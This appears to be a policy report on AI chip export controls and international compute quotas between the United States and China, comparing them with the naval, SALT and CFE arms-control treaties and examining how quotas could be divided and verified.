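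Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares all the chips installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese companies can use anywhere, which makes its US-to-China ratio lower than most. A rented Nvidia chip in Malaysia adds to the Chinese total but not to the American one, even if an American company owns it. Rhodium Group starts from a ratio of about 6, and this way of counting is probably the main reason that Parrack's 9 to 1 is higher. Removing the rented chips from ChinaTalk's estimate raises the ratio in the table from 5 to almost 8. Parrack's and Rhodium Group's figures can both be right. Parrack's is more useful for estimating what each country would have in a crisis, when a host government could cut off foreign tenants, while Rhodium Group's is more useful for estimating how much research Chinese companies can do today.

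Rhodium Group projects its ratio to 2030 under two American policies. Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the other, the administration and Congress enforce controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
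|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For the next year or so, American policy matters most. Enforcement makes the 2027 gap nearly twice as large, because China gets so much of its compute through smuggling and rental, and its own factories cannot replace that supply in time. By 2030, Chinese production matters just as much as American policy. Under enforcement, fast rather than slow growth in Chinese output cuts the gap from 17 to 5, a factor of 3.4. If output grows slowly, the choice of policy changes the gap by the same factor. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy between the two is most likely, with Washington afraid of Chinese retaliation and Beijing pursuing self-reliance anyway.

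### Slower research or a stronger chip industry

The argument about whether the controls work is mostly about which of the two 2030 columns applies under each policy. If Chinese output would grow at the same speed under either policy, enforcement leaves the United States much further ahead. If enforcement is what makes Chinese output grow quickly, the right comparison is diagonal, between a transactional policy with slow growth and enforcement with fast growth. The gap in 2030 is then 5 times in both cases, and enforcement has given the United States a greater advantage for a few years but also a stronger competitor.

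Anthropic argues that the controls have held China back. Chinese executives name compute as a main constraint, and one told an interviewer that the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge". Anthropic expects that if the United States also stopped chip smuggling, foreign chip rental and distillation, it could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. Its forecast is also well above the nine months that DeepSeek's researchers expect from losing distillation, though they did not estimate the effect of also losing rented chips. The executives' testimony is more persuasive because it contradicts the official Chinese position that the controls are futile, though executives may have their own reasons to want Beijing to allow imports.

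TrendForce, by contrast, finds that China's AI sector has not slowed and has sped up its work on a domestic supply chain. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American chips. The Cairo Review's essay adds that the controls reduce sales for American and allied chip companies, lead China to restrict rare earths in retaliation, and make cooperation on AI safety less likely. Anthropic expects the controls to help with cooperation, because it thinks the United States can engage China on safety most productively from a large lead.

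Anthropic points out that Beijing had started Made in China 2025, an industrial plan, and a national fund for the chip industry years before the controls began in 2022. But the controls brought Chinese chip designers new customers. Before them, Chinese AI companies had little reason to choose a Huawei chip over an Nvidia one, and a chip designer with few customers has less money and experience with which to improve. Beijing's behaviour since July 2025 suggests that the shift will last. It restricted the H20 just after the United States had allowed its export, and it approved fewer than half the H200s that the American rule might have allowed. Some of China's shortage is now its own choice, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to American policy.

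The short-run numbers support the first reading. Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and only part of that is due to the controls. Sales under the H200 rule alone might have supplied a million if both governments had let them go ahead. China has almost certainly had fewer chips than it would have had under free trade. Whether that remains true in 2030 depends on memory production and lithography. On current evidence, the slow-growth column looks more likely than the fast one. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

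The two readings are also about different quantities. The shortage of chips has not yet measurably lengthened the lag in China's models, and China's chip industry has grown but does not yet make many chips. The controls could have cut China's compute by half and still delayed its best models by only a few months, because distillation and published research let a follower copy advances it lacks the compute to discover itself.

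### How an agreed limit would differ

Selling a smuggled Nvidia chip is not a crime in China, and no Chinese official has a duty to stop it. If China had accepted a quota in exchange for an American one, its own police and customs officers would be responsible for enforcing it. In that respect, the record of the US controls exaggerates how much smuggling would occur under a quota. It may be a fair guide to a quota that a government had signed but did not intend to keep, though a government can hide chips much better than a smuggler who has to find customers.

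The controls also never tested a severe shortage, because China obtained so much compute through smuggling and overseas rental. These sources made up more than half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. China's compute grew in every year of the controls, though more slowly than that of the United States. An agreed freeze would stop that growth, and a proportional cut would reverse it. Neither has ever happened to a country with frontier AI companies, and the effects of a severe shortage may differ in kind from those of a mild one. A laboratory that loses a third of its chips can drop its least promising experiments, while one that loses nine tenths has to give up large training runs.

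Frequent rule changes make even the mild shortage hard to study. The US banned H20 sales to China and then allowed them again within four months in 2025, after which Chinese restrictions kept the chip out. A developer planning a training run a year ahead could not know which chips it would have, so it had good reason to stockpile and rent chips. Under a stable quota it would have less reason to do either, but it would also have time to adapt its methods to the chips it was allowed. Less stockpiling and renting would make the quota more effective, while adaptation would make it less so, and it is unclear from the Chinese record which effect would be larger.

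The most important difference between the controls and a shared cap is that the United States kept developing better models. Chinese companies always had a better model to learn from, and the lag they report is measured against US models that kept improving. A shared cap is meant to delay the date at which anyone reaches a given capability, which a policy designed to hold back only one side could not do. If both countries had stopped at the same level, Chinese companies would soon have had nothing new to learn through distillation. The controls also never offered China anything in return for restraint, so its resistance to them is poor evidence that it would reject an equal limit.

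Companies would probably respond to a quota in some of the ways Chinese companies responded to the chip controls. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, when compute ran short, placed daily limits on free users and cut off their longest conversations. Alibaba accepted slower growth in its cloud business. A company that expects to be in a race for years will protect its research and let its customers wait, so the first visible effect of a chip quota might be worse service for the public, while research continues for some time at close to its old pace.

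## Earlier quotas among rivals: warships, missiles and conventional forces

The evidence on limits that rivals accept for themselves comes from treaties on older weapons. The main naval powers limited their battleships in 1922, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launchers in 1972, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact capped their tanks, artillery and aircraft in 1990. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they show what governments did when a treaty limited one measure of their strength and left others unrestricted.

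### Battleships by the ton

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States began competing to build very large warships. Japan's naval spending nearly tripled, from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), and its navy took the largest share of the national budget. The United States was building seven battleships and six battle cruisers. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to stop building such ships, and to scrap some, if the other powers did the same.

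The resulting treaty covered capital ships, which it defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, above 10,000 tons or with guns wider than 8 inches. Its unit was the weight of a ship ready for war but without fuel. The delegates chose weight because it was simple to measure and because guns, armour and speed usually went with it. These are the tonnages in the treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922):

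| | Capital ships kept at the start | Long-run ceiling | Carrier ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The long-run ceilings set a 5:5:3 ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan. This allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage, close to the 60.2 percent it started with in the ships each country kept. Japanese naval leaders believed they needed at least 70 percent to defeat the United States in a war, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy*. The difference between 60 and 70 percent was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

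Japan accepted the smaller quota partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2012), thought Japan's smaller fleet made an invasion of the eastern Pacific unlikely, while the clause on bases gave Japan control of East Asian waters.

The treaty provided for no inspections. Each power told the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and how large the ship was.

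### A limit on each cruiser, but not on their number

The treaty limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and also capped their total tonnage. It limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but set no cap on total cruiser tonnage. Negotiators had tried to set one, but France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to restrict the cruisers and destroyers it would need against them.

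Cruisers had normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, but the first two American classes built under the treaty came in just under its 10,000-ton limit. According to a student history at StMU Research Scholars, the limit had become the new minimum. A training compute cap without a chip quota could have the same effect, because it would limit the size of training runs but not their number, as the treaty did with cruisers.

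The treaty was only partly responsible for the heavy cruiser. Fanning found that American officers had proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons in 1920, because they admired a British class of nearly that size and wanted ships that could cross the Pacific without refuelling. But with battleships frozen, navies competed mainly in cruisers. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit their numbers. Eight years after the first treaty, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines and extended the pause in replacing battleships through 1936.

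Japan's navy had already split between officers who accepted the treaties and officers who wanted to abandon them, and the dispute over the London compromise led to the assassination of the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to withdraw from the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of a second London conference on 15 January 1936, and the historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, dates the start of a new naval race to that conference's failure. Japan then built its Yamato-class battleships in great secrecy. They were the most powerful in the world when they joined the fleet in the early 1940s, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

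### Did the naval treaties slow the race?

The best evidence that the naval quotas slowed the race is the ships that were never built. The American navy had hoped to complete its wartime programme and have 820,000 tons of capital ships, but the treaty limited it to 525,000, about a third less. John Maurer, in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, credits the agreement with cancelling the battleship programmes that all three powers had planned to complete in the 1920s.

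Sceptics reply that governments would have cancelled many of those ships anyway. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty followed a political direction the three countries had already taken. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to budget on the assumption that no great war would come for ten years. Hughes realised that the American public would not pay for a large building programme. The pause was also incomplete. Fanning, borrowing a phrase of the time, writes that the race slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot". Britain could build two new battleships, and both Britain and the United States turned some hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them.

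The treaty probably reduced the number of battleships, but nobody can separate its effect from that of tight budgets. It may have mattered most for Japan, whose parliament had just approved an ambitious building programme and which had reason to fear the United States if it built alone. It is harder to establish whether naval competition slowed overall, because some of the effort went into cruisers and carriers.

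Historians also disagree about how much harm the treaties did. In the first serious history of the conference, published in 1940, Harold and Margaret Sprout argued that it had prevented an arms race but had encouraged the democracies to trust in good will for too long. Goldstein and Maurer go further in their introduction and blame the treaties for the slow rearmament of Britain and the United States in the 1930s. If they are right, the limits ended up slowing the powers that still believed in them more than Japan, which had decided to leave.

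### Frozen launchers and multiplying warheads

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May of that year, was the main limit on offensive weapons to come out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It limited the number of launchers, meaning silos for missiles on land and launch tubes on submarines. Each side would use its own satellites and other intelligence to check on the other, and both promised not to hide their launchers or interfere with the checking.

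The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building new silos after 1 July 1972, rather than negotiating a ratio. This preserved the Soviet Union's recently gained lead in land-based missiles. The United States could have up to 710 submarine missile tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but to go above their existing 656 and 740, each had to retire an old launcher for every new one.

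The agreement allowed both sides to modernise their missiles, and the United States was already fitting some of its own with several warheads that could strike separate targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper defending the agreement, projected that the number of warheads on the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, would rise from about 1,100 to 2,100. The force would then be able to strike almost twice as many targets with the same number of launchers.

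American planners had begun this programme before the agreement, so the freeze did not cause it. But the freeze did not restrict it either, and the Soviet Union could do the same with its larger number of land-based missiles. According to Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the Oxford political scientist Hedley Bull pointed out at the time that limits on battleships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, and warned that a deal covering only intercontinental weapons might also push effort elsewhere.

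Later negotiators moved slowly towards counting warheads. In 1974 the two sides agreed on a framework of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which no more than 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. This limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads, but not the total number of warheads. SALT II, the treaty based on this framework, followed in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. The START treaty of 1991 set a ceiling of 6,000 warheads for each side, nineteen years after the freeze on launchers.

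It is unclear how much the original freeze slowed anything. The American briefing paper says that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, and that the Soviet Union might not have intended to exceed its existing number either. Even if the freeze stopped no construction, it was useful to American planners because it gave them a five-year Soviet commitment where they previously had to guess at Soviet plans.

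A second treaty signed the same day had a clearer effect. It limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 launchers at each, and a later change cut the limit to one site. It also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based versions, so neither side could escape the limit by switching to a different type. The United States finished its one permitted site and mothballed it in 1975 as too expensive, according to *SALT Treaties*, a reference article. Because at least one side found the weapon poor value, the treaty is weak evidence about limits on a technology that both sides badly want.

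The two sides in SALT I also disagreed about whether to count allies' weapons. The Soviet Union counted the missile submarines of other NATO members on the American side and claimed the right to build more of its own if those fleets grew. The United States rejected this. A chip quota would raise the same question about chips in Britain, Japan or the Gulf that American companies own or can rent.

### Equal ceilings for unequal blocs

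The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990, counted five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact the same ceilings even though they started from different positions. *Reduction Years*, a chapter of a history of the treaty's inspections, gives their declared holdings:

| | Ceiling for each bloc | NATO | Warsaw Pact |
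|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

The Eastern states had to remove 34,665 pieces of equipment and the NATO states 12,914, most of which had belonged to East Germany before unification. NATO could have added aircraft, and both blocs could have added helicopters.

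The treaty left each bloc to divide its ceiling among its members, although no state could hold more than about a third of the equipment in the area. The Warsaw Pact settled its shares in a separate treaty in Budapest, where the Soviet Union accepted a limit of 13,150 tanks, slightly fewer than the 13,300 it could have had. NATO settled its shares informally. Afterwards a state could raise its ceiling only if another member of its bloc lowered its own by the same amount. NATO members also passed newer equipment to allies and destroyed the oldest, so the quota helped modernise some armies.

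Before the CFE treaty existed, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the limits would not apply. Otherwise it would have had to declare almost 80 percent more equipment than it did. It also reassigned three army divisions to the navy and claimed that naval forces were exempt. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) reports that American officials had expected the Soviet Union to destroy about 100,000 pieces, and that the figure fell to about 23,000.

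The committee did not treat this simply as cheating, because Soviet forces were already leaving Eastern Europe under other agreements, though Soviet officers also wanted to save equipment from destruction. Ratification stalled until June 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval equipment and promised to destroy at least 14,500 of the pieces it had moved. NATO could inspect destruction west of the Urals but had to rely on satellites further east.

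Large cuts followed. Between July 1992 and November 1995, Russia's holdings in the treaty area fell by 41 percent and American holdings there fell by 63 percent, although the Senate committee had expected that the United States would not have to destroy anything. The country with the lightest obligation made the deeper cut, which suggests that the end of the Cold War did more than the quota to reduce forces. *CFE Treaty*, a reference article, also calls the reduction in Soviet forces inconceivable had the Cold War not already been near its close. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* instead credits the treaty with effectively ending the military standoff. The timing favours the first view, since the Soviet withdrawal had begun before the treaty was signed, but inspections and binding ceilings probably made the cuts easier to trust.

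The limits did not last once hostility resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and withdrew on 7 November 2023 (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023). The United States suspended its own obligations a month later, citing both the withdrawal and Russia's war against Ukraine (Sullivan, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, 2023).

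### What carries over to chips

Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, so governments can count them, as they counted ships and tanks. But a quota on the number of chips would repeat the mistake of counting launchers, because a state could replace a million H100s with a million of Nvidia's 2026 chips and almost quadruple its computing power. A quota in H100-equivalents is closer to counting tonnage, but it still leaves out memory, the links between chips and, above all, better training methods.

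The history suggests that states will shift their effort into whatever a quota doesn't count, and that a second treaty to cover it may take many years. It also suggests that drafters should name the likely substitutes at the start, as the treaty on missile defence did. For AI, they would have to specify how a quota treats new chip designs and rented chips.

The Soviet move beyond the Urals shows the weakness of counting by location. If a quota covered the chips inside a country, companies would build new data centres in states outside the agreement. Counting by owner would prevent some of this, but it would miss rented chips. The Washington treaty is a useful precedent because it forbade members to build oversized warships for anyone else, or to sell or give their warships to foreign navies.

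Arguments over shares could be worse than in 1922. Japan resented being limited to 60 percent of American tonnage, and Chinese companies own only about 7 percent as much computing power as the five largest American owners. Under a freeze at present holdings, China would have to accept a far smaller share than the one Japan eventually rejected. Equal ceilings would avoid that grievance, but the Soviet Union, which had the larger forces, accepted equality only when it was already withdrawing. The United States is not giving up its lead in chips. Another option, modeled on the 1922 bases clause, is for the weaker side to accept a smaller share in return for a concession on something else.

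### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments limited battleships partly to save money. Most American businessmen came to support the treaty because they hoped for lower taxes, and even steel executives approved. Chips are different because companies own most of them and earn money by renting them out or running models on them. A chip quota would cost those companies revenue, and they could lobby their governments against it.

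Civilian uses also make it harder to define what a chip quota should cover. A battleship had no peaceful purpose, but the same chip can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer a customer's question. The Washington treaty had a smaller version of this problem with merchant ships, which a navy could arm in wartime. It did not count them, but it banned peacetime preparations for arming them, apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. The proposal to allow only slow links between groups of chips is similarly meant to permit civilian use while making forbidden use harder.

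Chips are also harder to inspect. Satellites could count missile silos, and an inspector could count tanks without learning how to build a better one. The trade-off between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe is much sharper for chips.

Speed is probably the greatest difference between these treaties and limits on AI. Japan walked out of the naval talks in 1936, but its new battleships joined the fleet only in the early 1940s, so its rivals had years to respond. A state with a million H100-equivalents could break out of a training cap in about a month. The Washington treaty let a navy replace a capital ship after twenty years, and scheduled a conference on new technology eight years after it took effect. If training efficiency tripled every year, the estimate MIRI uses, the same compute would be more than 6,000 times as effective after eight years, and about 240 times as effective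 after five, the term of SALT I. Negotiators would have to revise limits on AI far more often, and each revision would give a dissatisfied state another chance to contest its share.

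## How chip quotas could be divided between the United States, China and others

A chip quota needs a total and a rule for dividing it. Parrack puts the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute at 9 to 1, and negotiators would have to decide whether to keep or change that ratio. Japan abandoned the naval treaties after years of resentment over a less unequal ratio, 5 to 3 in favor of the United States. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a chip and which state each chip belongs to.

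### Ten million chips divided six ways

Suppose the United States holds 9 million H100-equivalents and China holds 1 million, and a treaty limits them to their current total of 10 million. The table compares six ways of dividing that total. Its last row shows a stricter version of equality, in which each country may hold only the 1 million China has now. The speeds come from the square-root rule, on the assumption that each country pools its chips in one research effort and that both have the same number of equally skilled researchers.

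| Rule | US chips (millions) | Chinese chips (millions) | Compute gap | US speed relative to China's | US speed, against today | Chinese speed, against today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present shares | 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradual narrowing, after six years | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 91% | 158% |
| Economic output, market exchange rates | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 83% | 196% |
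| Equal ceilings, 5 million each | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 75% | 224% |
| Economic output, adjusted for prices | 4.3 | 5.7 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 69% | 239% |
| Population | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 46% | 284% |
| Equal ceilings at China's present level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 33% | 100% |

Dividing the same chips differently does not slow research overall. If China's present research speed is 1, the two countries' combined speed is now 4. With 5 million chips each, their combined speed would rise to about 4.5, because an extra chip helps more where chips are scarce. The faster country would be a quarter slower than the United States is today, which would delay the frontier only modestly. Negotiators would have to lower the total number of chips to get a longer delay. Cutting both stocks to a fifth would slow both countries to 45 percent of their present speed and leave the ratio of their chips at 9 to 1.

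The ratio of chips between countries will matter more once AI systems do most of the research. A country with nine times as many chips as another will then also run nine times as many AI researchers, so its research will be nine times as fast instead of three times.

### Who gains and who loses

A freeze is the easiest rule for the United States to accept. China's research would run at a third of the American speed, so unless Chinese companies copied American work, their models would fall another eight months behind every year. That may still be better for China than no agreement. Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 range from a threefold gap to a 17-fold one. A Chinese government that expected the gap to shrink to threefold would refuse to freeze it at ninefold, but one that expected it to grow to 17-fold might sign. The American government would make the same comparison in reverse, so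 a freeze would suit both only if each expected to lose ground without one.

To make a freeze acceptable to China, the United States could let Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips to replace worn-out ones, or give them access to American models and methods. China would probably also demand a cap on training compute, because the United States could complete the same training run in a ninth of the time.

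Under equal ceilings of 5 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have to give up four ninths of its chips. China would gain much less at first than the table suggests, because it would need another 4 million to fill its quota, which is more than four years of Huawei's 2026 output. It could get them quickly only by importing, so it would want the treaty to guarantee its right to buy. The American lead in models would persist because both countries would be working at the same speed, but copying would gradually reduce it. In exchange for giving up chips, the United States might ask for limits on something China is good at, such as robotics.

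Setting both ceilings at 1 million would slow the United States to a third of its present speed, while China would lose only its future growth. This is the only rule in the table that would greatly slow the frontier, and it would also require the United States to give up the most hardware.

Dividing chips by population would give China, which has about 1.4 billion people to America's 340 million, eight times the chips it has now. No American government is likely to agree to that. Washington might be more open to dividing them by economic output, but which country would get more depends on how output is measured. The American economy is about 1.6 times the size of China's at market exchange rates, but about three quarters of its size after adjusting for lower Chinese prices.

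Other countries would have claims under either formula. India has slightly more people than China, and the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's population. Letting states sell permits they cannot use would be one way to reconcile such shares with the present distribution of computing power. India could then sell permits to American companies instead of building data centres. But if the United States could buy back every permit it had lost, the quota would transfer money without changing the balance of computing power. A treaty meant to change that balance would therefore have to limit purchases.

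In the gradual version, the United States each year replaces 250,000 fewer H100-equivalents than wear out, and China adds 250,000 to its stock. Huawei could supply these chips and replace China's worn-out ones if it kept up its 2026 output. American research would slow by only 9 percent over six years. Each step is small, and either government could stop if it caught the other cheating.

Narrowing the gap gradually could take too long. After one year the gap would still be 7 to 1, and American research would be 2.6 times as fast as China's. If the decisive advances come in 2027 or 2028, as some forecasters expect, China would in practice have accepted something close to a freeze. China would therefore want most of the narrowing to happen early, while the United States would want it to happen late.

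### What counts as a chip, and whose it is

All of these rules start from a count of current holdings, and the 9 to 1 ratio is only one estimate. IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputing at fivefold in 2025. If both sides accepted that figure, a freeze would make American research 2.2 times as fast as China's, rather than three times as fast.

The choice of unit can change the result even more. IFP estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 or 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China, depending on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their speed in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. The BIS measure, which multiplies speed by the number of bits, would remove most of that difference. But any single measure leaves out some aspect of performance, and designers would build chips to exploit the omission, as Nvidia did with the H20.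 A treaty could reduce this problem by limiting total memory bandwidth as well as total arithmetic speed.

A quota can leave out ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending one of the published plans, notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a phone or laptop that sells for less doesn't contain one. It is harder to decide whether a quota should cover gaming chips and other hardware that can do some AI work when used in large numbers.

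Ownership is more contentious, because a chip that an American company owns in Malaysia and rents to a Chinese developer could count against any of the three countries. Counting by location favours the country with the most data centres, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. By ChinaTalk's figures, counting by user instead would raise China's total by more than half. Counting a rented chip against the quotas of both the owner's and the renter's countries would stop either country from using rentals to get round its limit, but it would also discourage harmless trade.

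Countries that host data centers would have their own interests in how quotas are divided. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should decide which assets and workloads belong in which jurisdictions before today's investments become too costly to reverse. Under a quota, a Gulf state with cheap power might want its own allocation, or might accept American and Chinese chips on its territory in return for a share of their computing capacity.

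Quotas have to include military chips, or each government will label its extra chips as military. The Soviet Union tried a similar relabeling with three army divisions in 1990. Inspectors could count military chips without entering bases if they monitored the factories and recorded how many chips the armed forces received. This would not reveal what the chips are used for, and it would miss any chips the armed forces already had.

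Even a freeze needs a rule for new production, because countries have to replace old chips. If chips last five years, a country with 9 million H100-equivalents replaces about 1.8 million a year. Each new chip would have to match the performance of the one it replaces, and inspectors would have to watch the old chips being destroyed. If the United States secretly kept one retired chip in twenty, it would hide 90,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in under eleven months.

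A quota fixed in H100-equivalents covers fewer chips as they improve. One million H100-equivalents is about 260,000 of Nvidia's 2026 chips or 1.7 million of Huawei's, so China would have to buy, power and declare more than six times as many chips as the United States to use the same allowance. Both countries would also need a way to rate new designs, perhaps a joint laboratory that tests each chip before its maker can sell it.

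### How much error each rule can tolerate

Inspectors would have to verify how many chips exist, how many are being made and where they are. A quota alone would not require them to know what the chips are being used for, but adding a training compute cap would.

The accuracy required depends on what the quota is for. If it is meant to keep the two countries' research speeds in an agreed ratio, a moderate error does little harm. By the square-root rule, a state needs 21 percent more chips to do research 10 percent faster. The next table shows how many hidden chips would give each country that advantage and compares those numbers with the country's current stock.

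| Rule | Hidden US chips | Share of present US stock | Hidden Chinese chips | Share of present Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present shares | 1.9 million | 21% | 210,000 | 21% |
| Gradual narrowing, after six years | 1.6 million | 18% | 530,000 | 53% |
| Economic output, market exchange rates | 1.3 million | 14% | 810,000 | 81% |
| Equal ceilings, 5 million each | 1.05 million | 12% | 1.05 million | 105% |
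| Economic output, adjusted for prices | 900,000 | 10% | 1.2 million | 120% |
| Population | 410,000 | 5% | 1.7 million | 169% |
| Equal ceilings at China's present level | 210,000 | 2% | 210,000 | 21% |

A stricter quota for the United States requires China to count American chips more accurately. With both ceilings at 1 million, American officials would have to give up 8 million H100-equivalents, and hiding about one chip in forty would give them a 10 percent advantage. With both ceilings at 5 million, China could not gain a 10 percent advantage even by hiding every chip it has. It would have to acquire new ones secretly, so American inspectors could concentrate on factories and imports.

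Present knowledge of China's chips is much too imprecise for a freeze. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, six times the number of hidden chips that would matter. Smuggling also creates a legal difficulty. Under a freeze, declaring more chips would earn a country a larger quota, so China would have good reason to declare its smuggled chips. The United States would then have to recognise a larger Chinese quota because of purchases it had banned. If it refused, China would have a reason to keep those chips hidden.

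A quota meant to prevent a forbidden training run needs a much more accurate chip count, because the run depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Scher and colleagues make the same point in defending their plan to find existing chips instead of only tracking new ones. They do not think governments could rely on voluntary declarations, since each would assume the other was hiding chips. They would combine sales records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

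Location is easier to check if a chip can report it. The chip sends signed replies to servers in known places, and the reply time limits how far away it can be. This reveals only a general location and needs no visit, but anyone who extracted the chip's private key could make another machine impersonate it. To check how chips are used, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that could analyse the results without exposing secrets. According to the paper, this could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The paper is less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because neither military would want the other to examine them.

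### What the published plans divide

Under MIRI's draft, the 9 to 1 ratio would continue. It would matter less because nobody could use the chips to train a frontier model, though the United States could still run nine times as many copies of existing models. The United States and China would share political authority much more equally, since both would sit on the Executive Council and each could verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues admit the agreement gives up the American technological lead. The agreement would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

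They also considered the most severe form of equality, in which states destroy existing chips and dismantle the supply chain. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. They rejected this option because it would stop people from using today's AI models.

Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if its regulation of their use had been certified. This avoids an argument over national shares, but a rich state with certified regulations could buy as many chips as it could afford. The rule would have the most influence on countries that make no advanced chips. It would have little influence on the United States, whose companies design most of them, and its influence on China would decline as Huawei's output grew.

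The most elaborate plan for joint control is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both send auditors to check. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres called whitesites, which the other government may inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

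If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the missing 1.5 percent would be 750,000, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 39 days. The planners are more concerned with how fast a secret project could do research. In one version of the scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. By the square-root rule, with equally many researchers, the open projects together would work about 14 times as fast as the secret one. That fits the planners' estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It could take less time if the open projects publish methods that the secret one can use, or if someone discovers a much more efficient way to train.

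Plan A equalises access to AI more than ownership of chips. The United States and China raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same time, companies publish their training methods, and the resulting models are available worldwide. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that nations would also use a cap-and-trade system to limit the growth of their compute to one doubling a year. If both countries' chips doubled every year, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would stay at 9 to 1. China's main gain would be that American companies could no longer use their extra chips to pull ahead in capability.

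Kokotajlo proposes that both sides destroy the data centres built under the agreement if it collapses, because the compute overhang might be tenfold or even a hundredfold. To make this threat credible, each country would put data centres where the other could disable them. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction. Chinese data centres might go in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

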